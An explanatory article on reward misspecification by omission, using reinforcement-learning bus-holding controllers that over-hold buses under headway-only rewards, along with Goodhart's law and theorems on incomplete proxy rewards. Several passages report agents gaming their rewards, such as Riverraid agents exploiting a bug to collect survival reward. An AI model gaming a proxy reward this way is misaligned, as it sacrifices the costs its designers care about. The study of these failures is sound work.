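# Reward misspecification by omission: when a reward leaves out a cost the designer cares about

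## Bus holding, rewards and the missing cost

Reward misspecification by omission is a design fault in which the reward, the score a system is trained to increase, covers something the designer wants but leaves out a cost of getting it. Because the system isn't penalized for that cost, it tends to act more often or more strongly than the designer would have chosen. In a simple case, a controller rewarded only for keeping city buses evenly spaced can earn that reward by holding buses at stops, which delays the passengers on board.

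### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, meaning the facts about the situation that its designer chose to supply, then takes an action and receives a reward, a single number. The rule that turns states into actions is the agent's policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, so an action that earns little at once can still be best if it leads to larger rewards later. A consequence that changes no reward, now or later, does not affect which policy is best.

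*Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (Dong and Gayah, 2026) describes an agent that chooses how long a bus pauses at a stop, from a fixed set of options between zero and a maximum. Its state holds the distances to the nearest buses ahead and behind, plus eight numbers that describe the current stop. The agent receives its reward when the bus is next ready to leave a stop. The reward includes a term that is largest when the gap ahead equals the gap behind, a penalty for each new case of bunched buses, and a bonus that shrinks as the pause gets longer. A neural network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each possible pause, and the trained agent picks the pause with the highest estimate.

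Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, note that an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and that practising on live buses would bring complaints and operating costs long before the policy was any good, so researchers usually train in simulators. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, built a simulator from Chicago records, sampling travel times between stops from observed ones and modelling each passenger's journey separately. They then used the trained agent to advise supervisors on two real routes in 2022 and 2023. Shen and colleagues instead train on GPS logs of buses running without headway control, reasoning that a chance delay on the road affects the gaps between buses in the same way as a deliberate pause.

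### Why buses bunch

The headway is the time or distance between one bus and the next on the same line. Equal headways do not last without intervention. A bus that falls slightly behind finds more people at the next stop, because they have had longer to gather. It takes longer to load them and falls further behind. The bus after it finds fewer people and leaves sooner. Newell and Potts explained this in 1964. *Headway variability in public transport* (Tirachini, Godachevich and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, describes equal headways as an unstable equilibrium, in which any small deviation grows.

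How fast it grows depends on the passengers. Xuan, Argote and Daganzo (2011), in *A Dynamic Holding Strategy to Improve Bus Schedule Reliability and Commercial Speed*, write β for the minutes that each extra minute of headway adds to the loading time at a stop, and give 0.01 to 0.1 as typical values. With no control, and leaving random traffic delays aside, their equation for a bus comes to this:

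lateness at the next stop = (1 + β) × its lateness at this stop − β × the lateness of the bus in front at this stop

Suppose buses run six minutes apart, β is 0.05, and one bus reaches the first stop a minute late while all the others are on time. If nothing else goes wrong, twenty stops later that bus is 2.7 minutes late and the bus behind it is 2.5 minutes early. The gap between them has shrunk from five minutes to about fifty seconds.

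Real bus lines behave much like this. On a route in Chengdu that Shen and colleagues plotted for one day in March 2021, many buses left the terminal at nearly even headways and still bunched further along. Passengers then find a packed bus with a half-empty one close behind. The packed bus loads slowly because people getting on have to push past people getting off, which makes the bunching worse.

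### What holding does, and to whom

Holding means keeping a bus at a stop after boarding has finished, to even out the headways. It never makes a bus go faster. *Holding strategies in a bus-route model* (2007) illustrates this limitation with a late bus, A, and a second bus, B, that is gaining on it. Holding B can stop it from catching A, but A stays just as late.

A simple rule is to hold a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead. If a bus is four minutes behind the one in front and eight minutes ahead of the next, it waits two minutes and both gaps become six. Rodriguez and colleagues kept this rule as a fallback for their learned agent.

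In an invented but ordinary example, a bus with thirty people on board is held for two minutes, so they lose sixty passenger-minutes in total. At a later stop, two passengers arrive every minute. Eight people who would have caught the bus anyway each wait two minutes longer, while four who would have just missed it now catch it and save six minutes each. Another twelve take the following bus as before. The net saving at the stop is eight passenger-minutes. If a minute on board counts the same as a minute at a stop, the hold has to help about eight such stops to make up for the time lost on board.

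That estimate understates the benefit of holding for two reasons. Without the hold, the short gap would have kept shrinking, so the real saving grows from stop to stop. Tirachini and colleagues also report that passengers generally value a minute less at the stop more than a minute less on the bus. If a waiting minute counts double, the hold breaks even after four stops. The number of passengers on board matters just as much. If waiting and riding minutes count equally, the same hold breaks even after two or three stops with ten passengers instead of thirty, and after fifteen stops with sixty.

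So the same action can be good or bad depending on facts that aren't in the headways. Waiting time is the time a passenger spends at the stop before boarding, and travel time runs from arriving at the stop to getting off, including the wait. Yu, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Generic Bus Holding Control Strategies*, treat balanced headways and short travel times as conflicting objectives, because unreasonable holding can badly delay the people on board. Xuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about the older practice of holding buses to a timetable, which needs so much spare time in the schedule that it slows the whole service.

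Some amounts of holding can shorten waits without lengthening run times. In the second Chicago trial, supervisors held buses at three stops during the afternoon peak. Compared with the two weeks before, the average wait fell from 5.13 to 4.83 minutes, and the 90th-percentile run time fell from 71.9 to 71.2 minutes. A before-and-after comparison over a few weeks is modest evidence, but it is consistent with the review by Tirachini and colleagues, who point out that a hold lengthens the trip on which it happens, but steadier running can reduce the number of vehicles a line needs. The Chicago agent had also trained on a reward that counted both riding time and waiting time.

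### The average wait

For passengers who turn up without looking at a timetable, the average wait at a stop is

(H/2)(1 + (s/H)²)

where H is the mean headway and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how far individual headways stray from the mean. Tirachini and colleagues credit the formula to a 1972 paper by Osuna and Newell, *Control Strategies for an Idealized Public Transportation System*, which asked when to hold a vehicle and when to dispatch it, with the average wait per passenger as the quantity to minimise. The formula assumes that passengers arrive at random at a constant rate and that everyone can board the first bus that comes.

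With perfectly even headways, s is zero and the wait is half a headway. Ten buses an hour should then mean a three-minute wait, and *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) starts from the same guess. Uneven headways make the wait longer even when just as many buses come. A long gap takes up more of the hour than a short one, so a passenger is more likely to arrive during it, and also tends to wait longer. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) traces the effect to the same cause.

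The number of passengers who arrive during a gap between buses is proportional to the gap's length h, and they wait h/2 on average. The average wait over all passengers is therefore the mean of h² divided by 2H, which equals (H² + s²)/(2H), where H is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps.

If the ten buses instead run as five pairs, the gaps alternate between twelve minutes and zero. The mean headway is still six minutes, but s is now six as well, and the average wait doubles from three minutes to six because the second bus of each pair doesn't shorten anyone's wait. In the milder case, with gaps of four and eight minutes, s is two and the average wait is 3 minutes 20 seconds. The two-minute hold reduces that to three minutes, saving an average of twenty seconds per passenger.

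The part of the wait that comes from uneven headways, s²/(2H), is called excess waiting time, and London and Singapore base incentive payments to bus operators on it. It is a sound measure of waiting, within its assumptions, but it depends only on headways. As long as the mean headway stays the same, any hold that evens out the gaps improves the figure, whether the bus is empty or has sixty people on it.

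### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is everything the designer cares about, weighted by how much each part matters to the designer. For a bus line, it includes at least passengers' waiting time and time on board, and probably crowding and running costs too. The proxy reward is the reward the agent receives, which stands in for the true objective. An omitted cost is something the designer wants to keep low that has no term in the proxy reward. If the reward measures only how even the headways are, time on board is an omitted cost.

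One practical reason designers use headways is that the spacing of the buses is available at every moment. Yu and colleagues explain that a passenger's waiting time becomes known only when the passenger boards, and the travel time only when the passenger gets off, long after the agent made the decision that affected both.

A reward that omits a cost can look almost the same on paper as one that includes it. Dong and Gayah's reward multiplies the bonus for short holds by a weight, ω. When ω is zero, the reward no longer accounts for the time of the people on board, so a bus held for the longest permitted time earns exactly as much as one that leaves at once, provided that the spacing and bunching are the same.

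A positive but badly chosen ω would be a case of misweighting. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the term for a proxy that contains the same things as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. Their example is a traffic reward that counts commuting time and acceleration (included because of carbon emissions) but gives acceleration too little weight. Arithmetically, omission is misweighting with a weight of zero, but it deserves its own name because the repair is different. Someone can question a low weight in the code and raise it, but adjusting the existing weights cannot add a missing term.

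Pan and colleagues classify omitted costs a little differently. One of their proxy rewards, for an agent that sets social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, counts health and economic costs but ignores political cost. They call this "ontological" misspecification, meaning that the proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept. It seems plainer to say that the proxy gives political cost zero weight.

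Their other examples of that label do differ from omission, because the designer has remembered the right concern but measured it badly. A planner who wants less congestion might reward high average speed instead of short commutes. Or the planner might measure speed only on the highways, because covering every road costs too much, and so push the congestion into local streets. Pan and colleagues call this a fault of scope. The bus equivalent would be to measure headways by distance instead of time, even though passengers care how long they wait and a bus takes far longer to cover a kilometre in a traffic jam than on a clear road.

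Agents can also exploit a software bug rather than a missing cost. Pan and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Riverraid with a reward for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some of the agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, so they collected the survival reward without flying. Because the fault was in the simulator, adding a cost to the reward might have hidden the bug but would not have fixed it.

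People often discuss all of these faults under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what people want once it is optimised as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 in *Problems of monetary management*, a paper on Britain's unhappy experience with the monetary control system it adopted in 1971. In the wording that Goodhart (2006) repeats, a pattern in past statistics is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" when someone tries to use it for control. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities.

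The bus line fits Goodhart's original wording well. When nobody controls the buses, even headways go together with short waits, lighter crowding and quicker loading, so they are a fair sign that passengers are getting where they want to go. A controller can also produce even headways by holding buses, which uses up passengers' time, so the headways alone are no longer enough to tell whether anyone is arriving sooner.

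## How a headway-only reward holds buses too long

Evening out the headways shortens the wait at the stop, but each further improvement saves less time than the last. Each second of holding still delays everyone on board by a second, however even the headways already are. An agent rewarded only for even headways gets no signal when more holding stops being worthwhile.

### Small gains from the last bit of evenness

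Suppose buses run 360 seconds apart on average, with a standard deviation of 180 seconds. The wait formula gives an average wait of 225 seconds, of which 180 come from the frequency of service and 45 from uneven spacing. Cutting the standard deviation to 60 seconds reduces the average wait to 185 seconds. From there, cutting it to 30 would save less than four more seconds, and perfect spacing would save only five.

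This is because the part of the wait due to unevenness, s²/(2H), depends on the square of the standard deviation, s. Taking one second off s saves about s/H seconds of waiting, which is half a second when s is 180 seconds, a sixth of a second when it is 60 and a twelfth when it is 30.

A rider who loses 8 seconds at each of five control stops, the stops where the operator holds buses, loses 40 seconds in total. If this holding cut the standard deviation from 180 to 60 seconds, it also saves the rider 40 seconds, so the rider breaks even. A rider who passes two control stops comes out 24 seconds ahead, and one who passes ten ends up 40 seconds behind.

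If the operator then raises the average hold to 10 seconds to get the standard deviation down to 30, the five-stop rider spends another 10 seconds on the bus and saves less than 4 seconds of waiting. The change would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.75 seconds of holding per stop, or 1.5 seconds if a waiting minute counts double.

This sum leaves out some effects of holding. Evenly spaced buses load faster, which recovers some of the time lost to holding. But on a loop with a fixed number of buses, holding lengthens every lap and therefore the mean headway. With six buses and eight stops, an average hold of 15 seconds per stop adds two minutes to the lap and 20 seconds to the headway. Even with perfect spacing, passengers then wait 10 seconds longer on average.

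A reward can also give even spacing a different value than it has for passengers. The spacing term in Dong and Gayah's reward is exp(−d), where d is the difference between the gaps ahead and behind, each measured as a fraction of the route. Reducing d from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the term by 0.046, and reducing it from 0.05 to zero raises it by another 0.049. Waiting depends on the square of the difference, so the second reduction saves passengers only a third as much waiting as the first. An agent trained on the spacing term alone would still earn slightly more for the second. Dong and Gayah's reward also includes a bonus for short holds, which counteracts this.

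### Three simulated bus systems

Researchers know about this cost. *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021) includes a term that penalises holding, to prevent "excessive control decisions". Rewards are still commonly based on headways. For example, *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) computes each bus's reward from the gaps ahead and behind, to keep buses evenly spaced and on schedule.

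Yu and colleagues provide the most direct test of what a headway-only reward does to travel times. They simulated three bus systems:

- One invented line, a loop of 10.66 km with six buses and eight stops. Buses take exactly four minutes between stops, so only the arrival of passengers is random.
- Two real lines in Beijing, Line 1 and Line 52, with 27 stops each, eight of them shared. Buses leave every five minutes, and travel times between stops vary at random. Passenger numbers come from smart-card records for one weekday morning in May 2019.
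- Six real lines between 8 and 13 km long that share some stops. Yu and colleagues scaled up the recorded passenger numbers here, to represent busy lines that need holding.

In each system, every controller ran in four-hour simulations with 30 random seeds, each giving a different draw of passengers and, on the real lines, traffic. The learned controllers decided every five seconds whether to keep holding a bus, up to a limit of 90 seconds.

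The headway-only agent gained reward when the gaps ahead of and behind a bus became more equal, and lost reward when they became less equal. Yu and colleagues tested a second agent on the one-line and two-line systems, with a reward based on the total travel time of all passengers. They also trained an agent on a multi-term reward, written by the language model GPT-4, that penalizes holding as well as uneven headways.

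For comparison, they used a fixed headway rule, which involves no learning or reward. When the gap behind a bus is larger than the gap ahead, the rule holds the bus until the gaps match or 90 seconds have passed. They also ran every system with no holding.

### Longer trips on the six lines

On the six-line system the headway-only agent produced the longest trips. Subtracting the average wait from the average travel time gives the time on board:

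| Controller | Travel time (s) | Waiting (s) | On board (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway-only agent | 930.38 | 168.62 | 761.76 |
| No holding | 914.72 | 187.12 | 727.60 |
| Headway rule | 905.93 | 166.75 | 739.18 |
| Agent with multi-term reward | 901.31 | 169.07 | 732.24 |

Compared with no holding, the headway-only agent cut passengers' waiting time by about 18.5 seconds but added about 34 seconds on board, so the average trip was nearly 16 seconds longer. The headway rule cut waiting time slightly more and added less than 12 seconds on board.

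Whether the agent did worse than no holding depends on how much waiting at the stop counts relative to riding. If waiting counts double, the waiting time the agent saved is worth 37 seconds of riding, slightly more than the 34 seconds it added to the ride. The agent and no holding are tied when a second of waiting counts as about 1.85 seconds of riding. No weighting puts the agent ahead of the headway rule, because the agent's passengers spent longer both at the stop and on the bus.

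The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If the spread that Yu and colleagues report is the standard deviation across the 30 seeds, the 16-second gap between the headway-only agent and no holding is a little over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The multi-term reward's advantage over the headway rule is under five seconds and could easily be due to chance.

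Travel times were longer with the headway-only agent than with no holding on five of the six lines. The exception was Line 111, where the agent saved about three seconds. The worst result was on Line 103, where the agent cut waiting by 22 seconds but added about 61 seconds on board.

### Where balancing the headways worked

On the invented loop, balancing the headways worked almost as well as the best controller. Average travel time was 1,349 seconds with the headway rule and 1,343 with the best agent that had a multi-term reward. The headway-only agent averaged 1,395 seconds, and the average with no holding was 1,607.

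The main difference is how badly the buses bunched without holding. On the loop, the standard deviation of the headways reached 411 seconds and passengers waited 441 seconds on average. The same six buses kept circling for four hours, so a bad gap could carry over from one lap to the next. On the real lines, a new bus left the terminal every five minutes. Even clumsy holding helped overall on the loop because there was so much waiting to reduce.

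Passengers there also spent about 40 seconds less on the bus with the headway rule than with no holding, even though buses were held for an average of 12 seconds per stop. Yu and colleagues suggest that a similar effect in the two-line system occurs because late, crowded buses load slowly, which delays the many passengers on board. Preventing those delays can save more riding time than holding adds.

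In the two-line system, the headway-only agent reduced average travel time across both lines from 1,490 seconds with no holding to 1,471, while the headway rule reduced it to 1,465. But the agent's gain came entirely from Line 1, where it shortened the average trip by 62 seconds, including 28 seconds on board. On Line 52 it lengthened the average trip by 30 seconds. It held buses there for an average of 23 seconds per stop, or about ten minutes over 27 stops.

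Yu and colleagues also generated 30 random bus systems, with two to ten lines each, and compared the headway rule with no holding and with the multi-term reward. Two of the systems are identical in every number they report. The headway rule gave shorter average trips than no holding in all 30. The test did not include the headway-only agent, but it shows that evening out headways can be a good aim on long, busy lines.

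Saw and co-workers (2020) had similar success with a spacing reward on a simulated loop, where buses learned both to hold and to leave before everyone had boarded. This behaviour minimised the average wait, which a spacing reward should improve, but that result does not show what happened to total travel time.

### How much the missing cost explains

Leaving riding time out of the reward can't fully explain why the agent held buses too long in the six-line result. The headway rule also ignores riding time, yet on those same lines it shortened the average trip by nearly nine seconds compared with no holding.

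Part of the difference is that the rule holds a bus only when the gap behind is larger than the gap ahead, and releases it once the gaps match. The agent had to learn when to stop holding, and it seems not to have learned this very well. In the two-line system, it held buses for 16 seconds per stop on Line 1 and 23 on Line 52, against 12 and 10 with the rule. Its headways were still less even, with standard deviations of 82 and 69 seconds against 58 and 52. If the agent had simply pursued even headways too successfully, its headways would have been more even than the rule's.

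The agent and the headway rule also had slightly different aims. Where several lines share stops, the agent's reward adds up a score for each line, so it depends on the gaps to buses on other lines as well as on the bus's own line. Yu and colleagues describe the headway rule only in terms of one gap ahead and one behind.

Yu and colleagues trained both the headway-only and multi-term agents on the two-line system, then tested them without further training on the six lines, which were shorter and had different passengers. The multi-term agent performed better, so moving to new lines doesn't necessarily make a controller fail, but the move may have hurt the headway-only agent more. The 30 seeds can't show whether it did, because they vary the test conditions, and Yu and colleagues do not report training the headway-only agent more than once.

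Learned bus controllers may also fail for reasons other than a missing cost. Wang (2022), in *Integrating Conventional Headway Control with Reinforcement Learning to Avoid Bus Bunching*, simulated 16 buses on a 9.21 km route at seven levels of passenger demand. Ordinary reinforcement learning broke down when demand was very high, while a fixed rule that uses the gaps ahead and behind stayed stable. The reward in Wang's own design, taken from earlier work on learned bus control, includes a term for short holds. If the ordinary agent used the same reward, an omitted holding cost did not cause its failure.

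The agent that Yu and colleagues rewarded for total travel time is a more extreme case. Although its reward covered both waiting and riding, the agent held buses for almost the full 90 seconds at every stop on the one-line loop. The average trip took 2,353 seconds, the longest of any controller in that test. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the reward arriving too rarely for the agent to learn from it. On the two Beijing lines, an agent with the same kind of reward hardly held buses.

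Two planning methods that Yu and colleagues tested on the loop also held buses too long. The methods chose holding times by minimising total waiting time, with no penalty for time on board. Both held buses for about 37 seconds per stop and made the average trip between 150 and 200 seconds longer than it was with no holding. Waiting time, which they were supposed to minimise, stayed almost unchanged under one method and rose by a minute under the other. Yu and colleagues had deliberately left out travel time because they expected that minimising it over a planning period of only 2,000 seconds would lead to no holding at all.

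### Passengers who had not arrived

Unfinished trips also weaken the comparisons with no holding. In the two-line system, 12.03% of passengers without holding had not completed their trips when the four-hour simulation ended, compared with 1.07% under the multi-term reward. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher figure to long gaps between buses and a shortage of space on board.

Travel time is counted until a passenger gets off, so anyone still waiting or riding at the end has no complete travel time. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they treated these passengers, but the definition suggests that the averages cover only completed trips. If so, the averages for no holding leave out many of the passengers whom bunching delayed most, which makes no holding look better than it was.

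Counting unfinished trips in the two-line system would strengthen the case for holding and might erase the apparent harm on Line 52. Yu and colleagues don't report what share of trips went unfinished in the six-line system, but a small number would be enough to change the result. If an extra two passengers in every hundred had failed to finish without holding, and their full journeys would have averaged 28 minutes, counting them would close the gap of nearly 16 seconds between no holding and the headway-only agent.

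The clearest evidence therefore comes from a line with little bunching, where few passengers are likely to have been stranded. On Line 38, one of the shortest of the six, passengers waited an average of 152.62 seconds when no buses were held. Buses left every five minutes, so perfectly even service would have reduced the average wait to 150 seconds, a saving of less than three seconds.

The headway rule cut the average wait by one second but added 20 seconds on board, making the average trip 19 seconds longer. It evened out the headways as designed, nearly halving their standard deviation from 85 to 45 seconds. The rule involves no learning, so poor learning can't explain the longer trips. The headway-only agent had a similar effect, cutting the wait by about one second and adding 17 seconds on board. Yu and colleagues single out Line 55 as the one line where their multi-term reward failed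 to give the shortest trips, but their figures show that trips on Line 38 were also shorter without holding than under any controller.

The two-line results support the same conclusion without relying on the no-holding case. The multi-term reward led to much less even headways than the headway rule on both lines, but about 40% less holding and an average trip 21 seconds shorter. Among controllers that prevented most of the bunching, the one with the most even headways did not have the shortest trips.

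### What transit researchers already knew

Transit researchers weighed regularity against onboard delay long before anyone trained an agent to hold buses. In *On Controlling Randomness in Transit Operations* (1974), Barnett looked for the holding strategy at a single control stop that was best in terms of both the average wait at that stop and the average delay to riders already on the vehicle, and used data from a Boston subway line to propose improvements. The reward that Rodriguez and colleagues used in Chicago applies the same principle to everyone a hold affects before the next control stop.

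*Comparing Bus Holding Methods With and Without Real-Time Predictions* (Berrebi, Hans and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful numbers on the trade-off. It compares seven holding rules using records from route 72 in Portland, Oregon, where buses run seven or eight minutes apart in the afternoon peak. It measures unevenness as (s/H)², the squared ratio of the standard deviation of headways to their mean, which also appears in the wait formula. Unevenness was 42% when buses reached the control stop.

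One rule, which combines the gap ahead with the predicted arrival of the next bus, reduced this to about 13% with an average hold of 98 seconds. Another, which predicts the arrival of every following bus, reduced it to 7% with an average hold of 160 seconds. For a headway of seven and a half minutes, the wait formula gives average waits of about 320 seconds before control, 254 at 13% and 241 at 7%. So the first 98 seconds of holding saved each person boarding 65 seconds of waiting, and the next 62 seconds saved only 13 or 14.

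Holding delays passengers already on the bus, not the people waiting at stops. Berrebi and colleagues chose to hold buses beside a light-rail station, where more people get on and off than anywhere else on the route, so that few passengers would sit through the hold. They also reported regularity and holding time separately because transit agencies may value them differently.

Holding time also depends on how a rule evens the headways. A strict rule that uses only the gap ahead, holding each bus until that gap reaches the scheduled headway, also reached 7% in Portland but needed an average hold of 255 seconds. The holds add up because one late bus delays every bus behind it.

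Suppose buses are due at a control stop every six minutes and one is three minutes late. The next bus arrives on time, three minutes behind it, so the strict rule holds it for three minutes. The bus after that is also on time and is also held for three minutes, as is every later bus. A rule that holds each bus for half the difference between the gaps ahead and behind would hold the first on-time bus for a minute and a half, the next for 45 seconds, and so on. These holds total three minutes.

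Holding time rises further with more control stops. When Berrebi and colleagues applied the strict rule at eight stops, it improved (s/H)² by about four percentage points over their own prediction rule but added 266 seconds of holding. By the wait formula, a four-point improvement saves about nine seconds of waiting. Spreading holds over many stops does share the delay more evenly among passengers. Berrebi and colleagues warn that the most efficient combinations concentrate it on those who ride through a few places.

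Cats, Nabavi Larijani and colleagues (2013), in *Impacts of Holding Control Strategies on Transit Performance*, cite an earlier finding that adding stops where buses can be held eventually does more harm than good. In their simulation of a busy Stockholm line, passengers saved the most time under a rule that balanced the gaps ahead of and behind each bus and limited how long it could be held. This rule was also the most efficient for the operator in terms of fleet costs.

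*Holding Control of Bus Bunching without Explicit Service Headways* (Zimmermann, Kraus and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing the headway target itself. In a simulated busway corridor, it compares several headway rules with a controller that had no target headway and minimised passengers' delays at stations and on board. Buses under this controller were less evenly spaced than under strict headway control, but total delay was lower than under any of the headway rules tested, and 29% lower than with no control.

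Holding rules that count both kinds of delay can still prevent bad bunching. Delgado Breinbauer, Muñoz Abogabir and Giesen Encina (2012), in *How much can holding and/or limiting boarding improve transit performance?*, also minimised total delays and cut excess waiting time, the part caused by uneven headways, by up to 77%. Limiting how many people could board as well, which speeds a bus up, brought a significant further benefit only when buses were frequent and demand was high.

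Trials on real streets have mostly measured the benefits of holding. In *Translating research to practice*, Berrebi, Crudden and Watkins (2018) tested a prediction-based holding method on three routes and measured headway steadiness, hold length and average wait. Waiting at stops fell on all three routes, but in some cases the buses needed longer holds than under the schedule. Whether passengers on those buses reached their destinations sooner depends on how many were on board during the holds.

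## Why an optimiser runs up a cost it is not charged for

Holding buses too long is one case of a general problem. A model with one choice and one missing cost shows how far an agent will overshoot the right amount.

### One choice and one missing cost

Suppose an intervention of size h has a benefit of ah − bh²/2 and a cost of ch, where a, b and c are positive numbers. Increasing h adds benefit at the rate a − bh, which falls as h grows, and cost at the constant rate c. The true objective is benefit minus cost, so it is highest where the two rates are equal, at h = (a − c)/b. An agent whose reward counts only the benefit increases h until a − bh reaches zero, at h = a/b, which overshoots the best value by c/b.

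The best choice is worth (a − c)²/(2b) to the designer, and the agent's choice is worth a(a − 2c)/(2b). The difference is the loss, c²/(2b). Doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent's choice is worse than doing nothing once c exceeds a/2. (These formulas assume that c is no larger than a. Beyond that, the best choice is to do nothing, and the loss is a(2c − a)/(2b).)

The two-minute hold from the earlier bus example fits this model. The gap ahead of the bus is four minutes and the gap behind it is eight. Two passengers a minute arrive at a later stop, so a gap of g minutes produces g² passenger-minutes of waiting. Without the hold, the total is 4² + 8² = 80. A hold of h minutes changes this to (4 + h)² + (8 − h)², a saving of 8h − 2h². If the hold saves this much at each of five stops, the benefit is 40h − 10h², so a is 40 and b is 20. The cost rate, c, is the number of people on board.

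An agent rewarded only for shorter waits holds the bus for two minutes, however many people are on it. The table gives the results in passenger-minutes, counting a minute on board the same as a minute at a stop:

| People on board | Best hold (minutes) | Gain from best hold | Gain from two-minute hold | Loss from the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
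| 30 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −20 | 22.5 |

The loss grows with the square of the missing cost, so leaving out a small cost does little damage. With five people on board, the two-minute hold achieves about 98% of the best possible gain. The loss is also larger when b is small, because the agent then goes further before the benefit fades.

### Benefits that never level off

If the benefit is ah, each extra unit of intervention adds the same benefit, a, so the agent chooses the largest intervention available, H. When the missing cost per unit, c, is less than a, the designer would have chosen H too, so the omission changes nothing. When c is greater than a, the right choice was to do nothing, and the agent's choice leaves the designer (c − a)H worse off.

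Control engineers call behaviour that switches between two extremes bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain why trained agents so often end up with it. They consider a system in which the action, u, can take any value from −1 to 1 and changes the system's rate of movement in proportion to its size. The objective is a reward for the states the system passes through, minus a cost for the actions.

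A standard result in optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle, reduces the choice at each moment to making ku − cost(u) as large as possible. Here k is the future value of a small push in the positive direction. The shape of the cost then determines the best action:

- With no cost, ku is a straight line, so the best action is 1 when k is positive and −1 when it is negative.
- With a cost equal to the size of u, the best action is zero while k lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
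- With a cost of u², the best action is k/2, up to the limits of −1 and 1.

Only the action's immediate effect has to be linear, so the reward can depend on the state in any way. Bang-bang control can therefore appear even where the benefit levels off in the long run. A single decision to hold a bus for h minutes is different, because a long enough hold takes the bus past the point where the gaps are equal. The result is also exact only in continuous time, which Seyde and colleagues approximate with short time steps.

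They tested the idea on eight simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run. Only two of the eight rewards include a cost for actions. On most tasks, agents that could choose only the maximum or minimum value of each action did about as well as agents that could choose any value in the range, and the unrestricted agents often chose the extremes anyway. One of the two tasks with an action cost is to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. There, the unrestricted agent used extreme actions to raise the pole and actions close to zero to keep it steady. On a physical robot, constant switching between extremes uses energy and wears out parts, but most of the simulated rewards include no cost for either.

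### Several goods and one limited resource

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a more general case, in which the agent can always get more of what the reward includes by giving up something it leaves out. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, each of which the designer wants to be high. A cost is represented by its opposite, such as passenger time not lost to holding. The designer's utility, which is the true objective here, rises whenever any attribute rises.

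A resource constraint limits which states are possible. Every attribute uses some of the resource, so once the resource has run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent's proxy reward depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and increases with each of those J. The agent moves the world gradually through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, the agent raises it indefinitely.

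Theorem 1 shows that if the state settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the reward, so the state would not have been the best one for the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome need not be bad, since an attribute at its floor may still be acceptable.

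Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact. In this setting, that means no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at u or above. If this condition holds, then for any u, however low, and any missing attribute, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy leaves utility at u or below.

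The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. The set of states at least as good as u is compact, so the proxy reaches its highest value within the set at some state. From that state, the agent can lower the missing attribute a little further and raise one in the proxy, provided the missing attribute is above its floor. The proxy can therefore go higher than it does anywhere in the set, so an agent that maximises it must leave the set. Conversely, if the condition fails for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to u or better.

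They also identify a situation in which the condition holds. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate amounts, one for each attribute, and every attribute must use the resource at no less than some fixed rate. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, which they call sensitivity, must never increase and must shrink towards zero. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the theorem isn't confined to unusual cases.

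Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion about unlimited harm is easier to overstate. A firm lower limit on the missing attribute limits the damage, just as a 90-second limit on each hold limits how long a bus can delay its passengers. The model also assumes that sacrificing a missing attribute always increases a rewarded one. Holding a bus stops improving the headways once they are even, so an agent that optimises them correctly has no reason to use up the rest of the passengers' time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, including updating the proxy as the state changes.

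### A recommender with four attributes

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. It leaves out diversity, which is also hard to measure, and well-being, which is the hardest.

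For illustration, let the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a floor of zero. Their squares add up to 80, so the agent has some of the resource to spare. If it always takes the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
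| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

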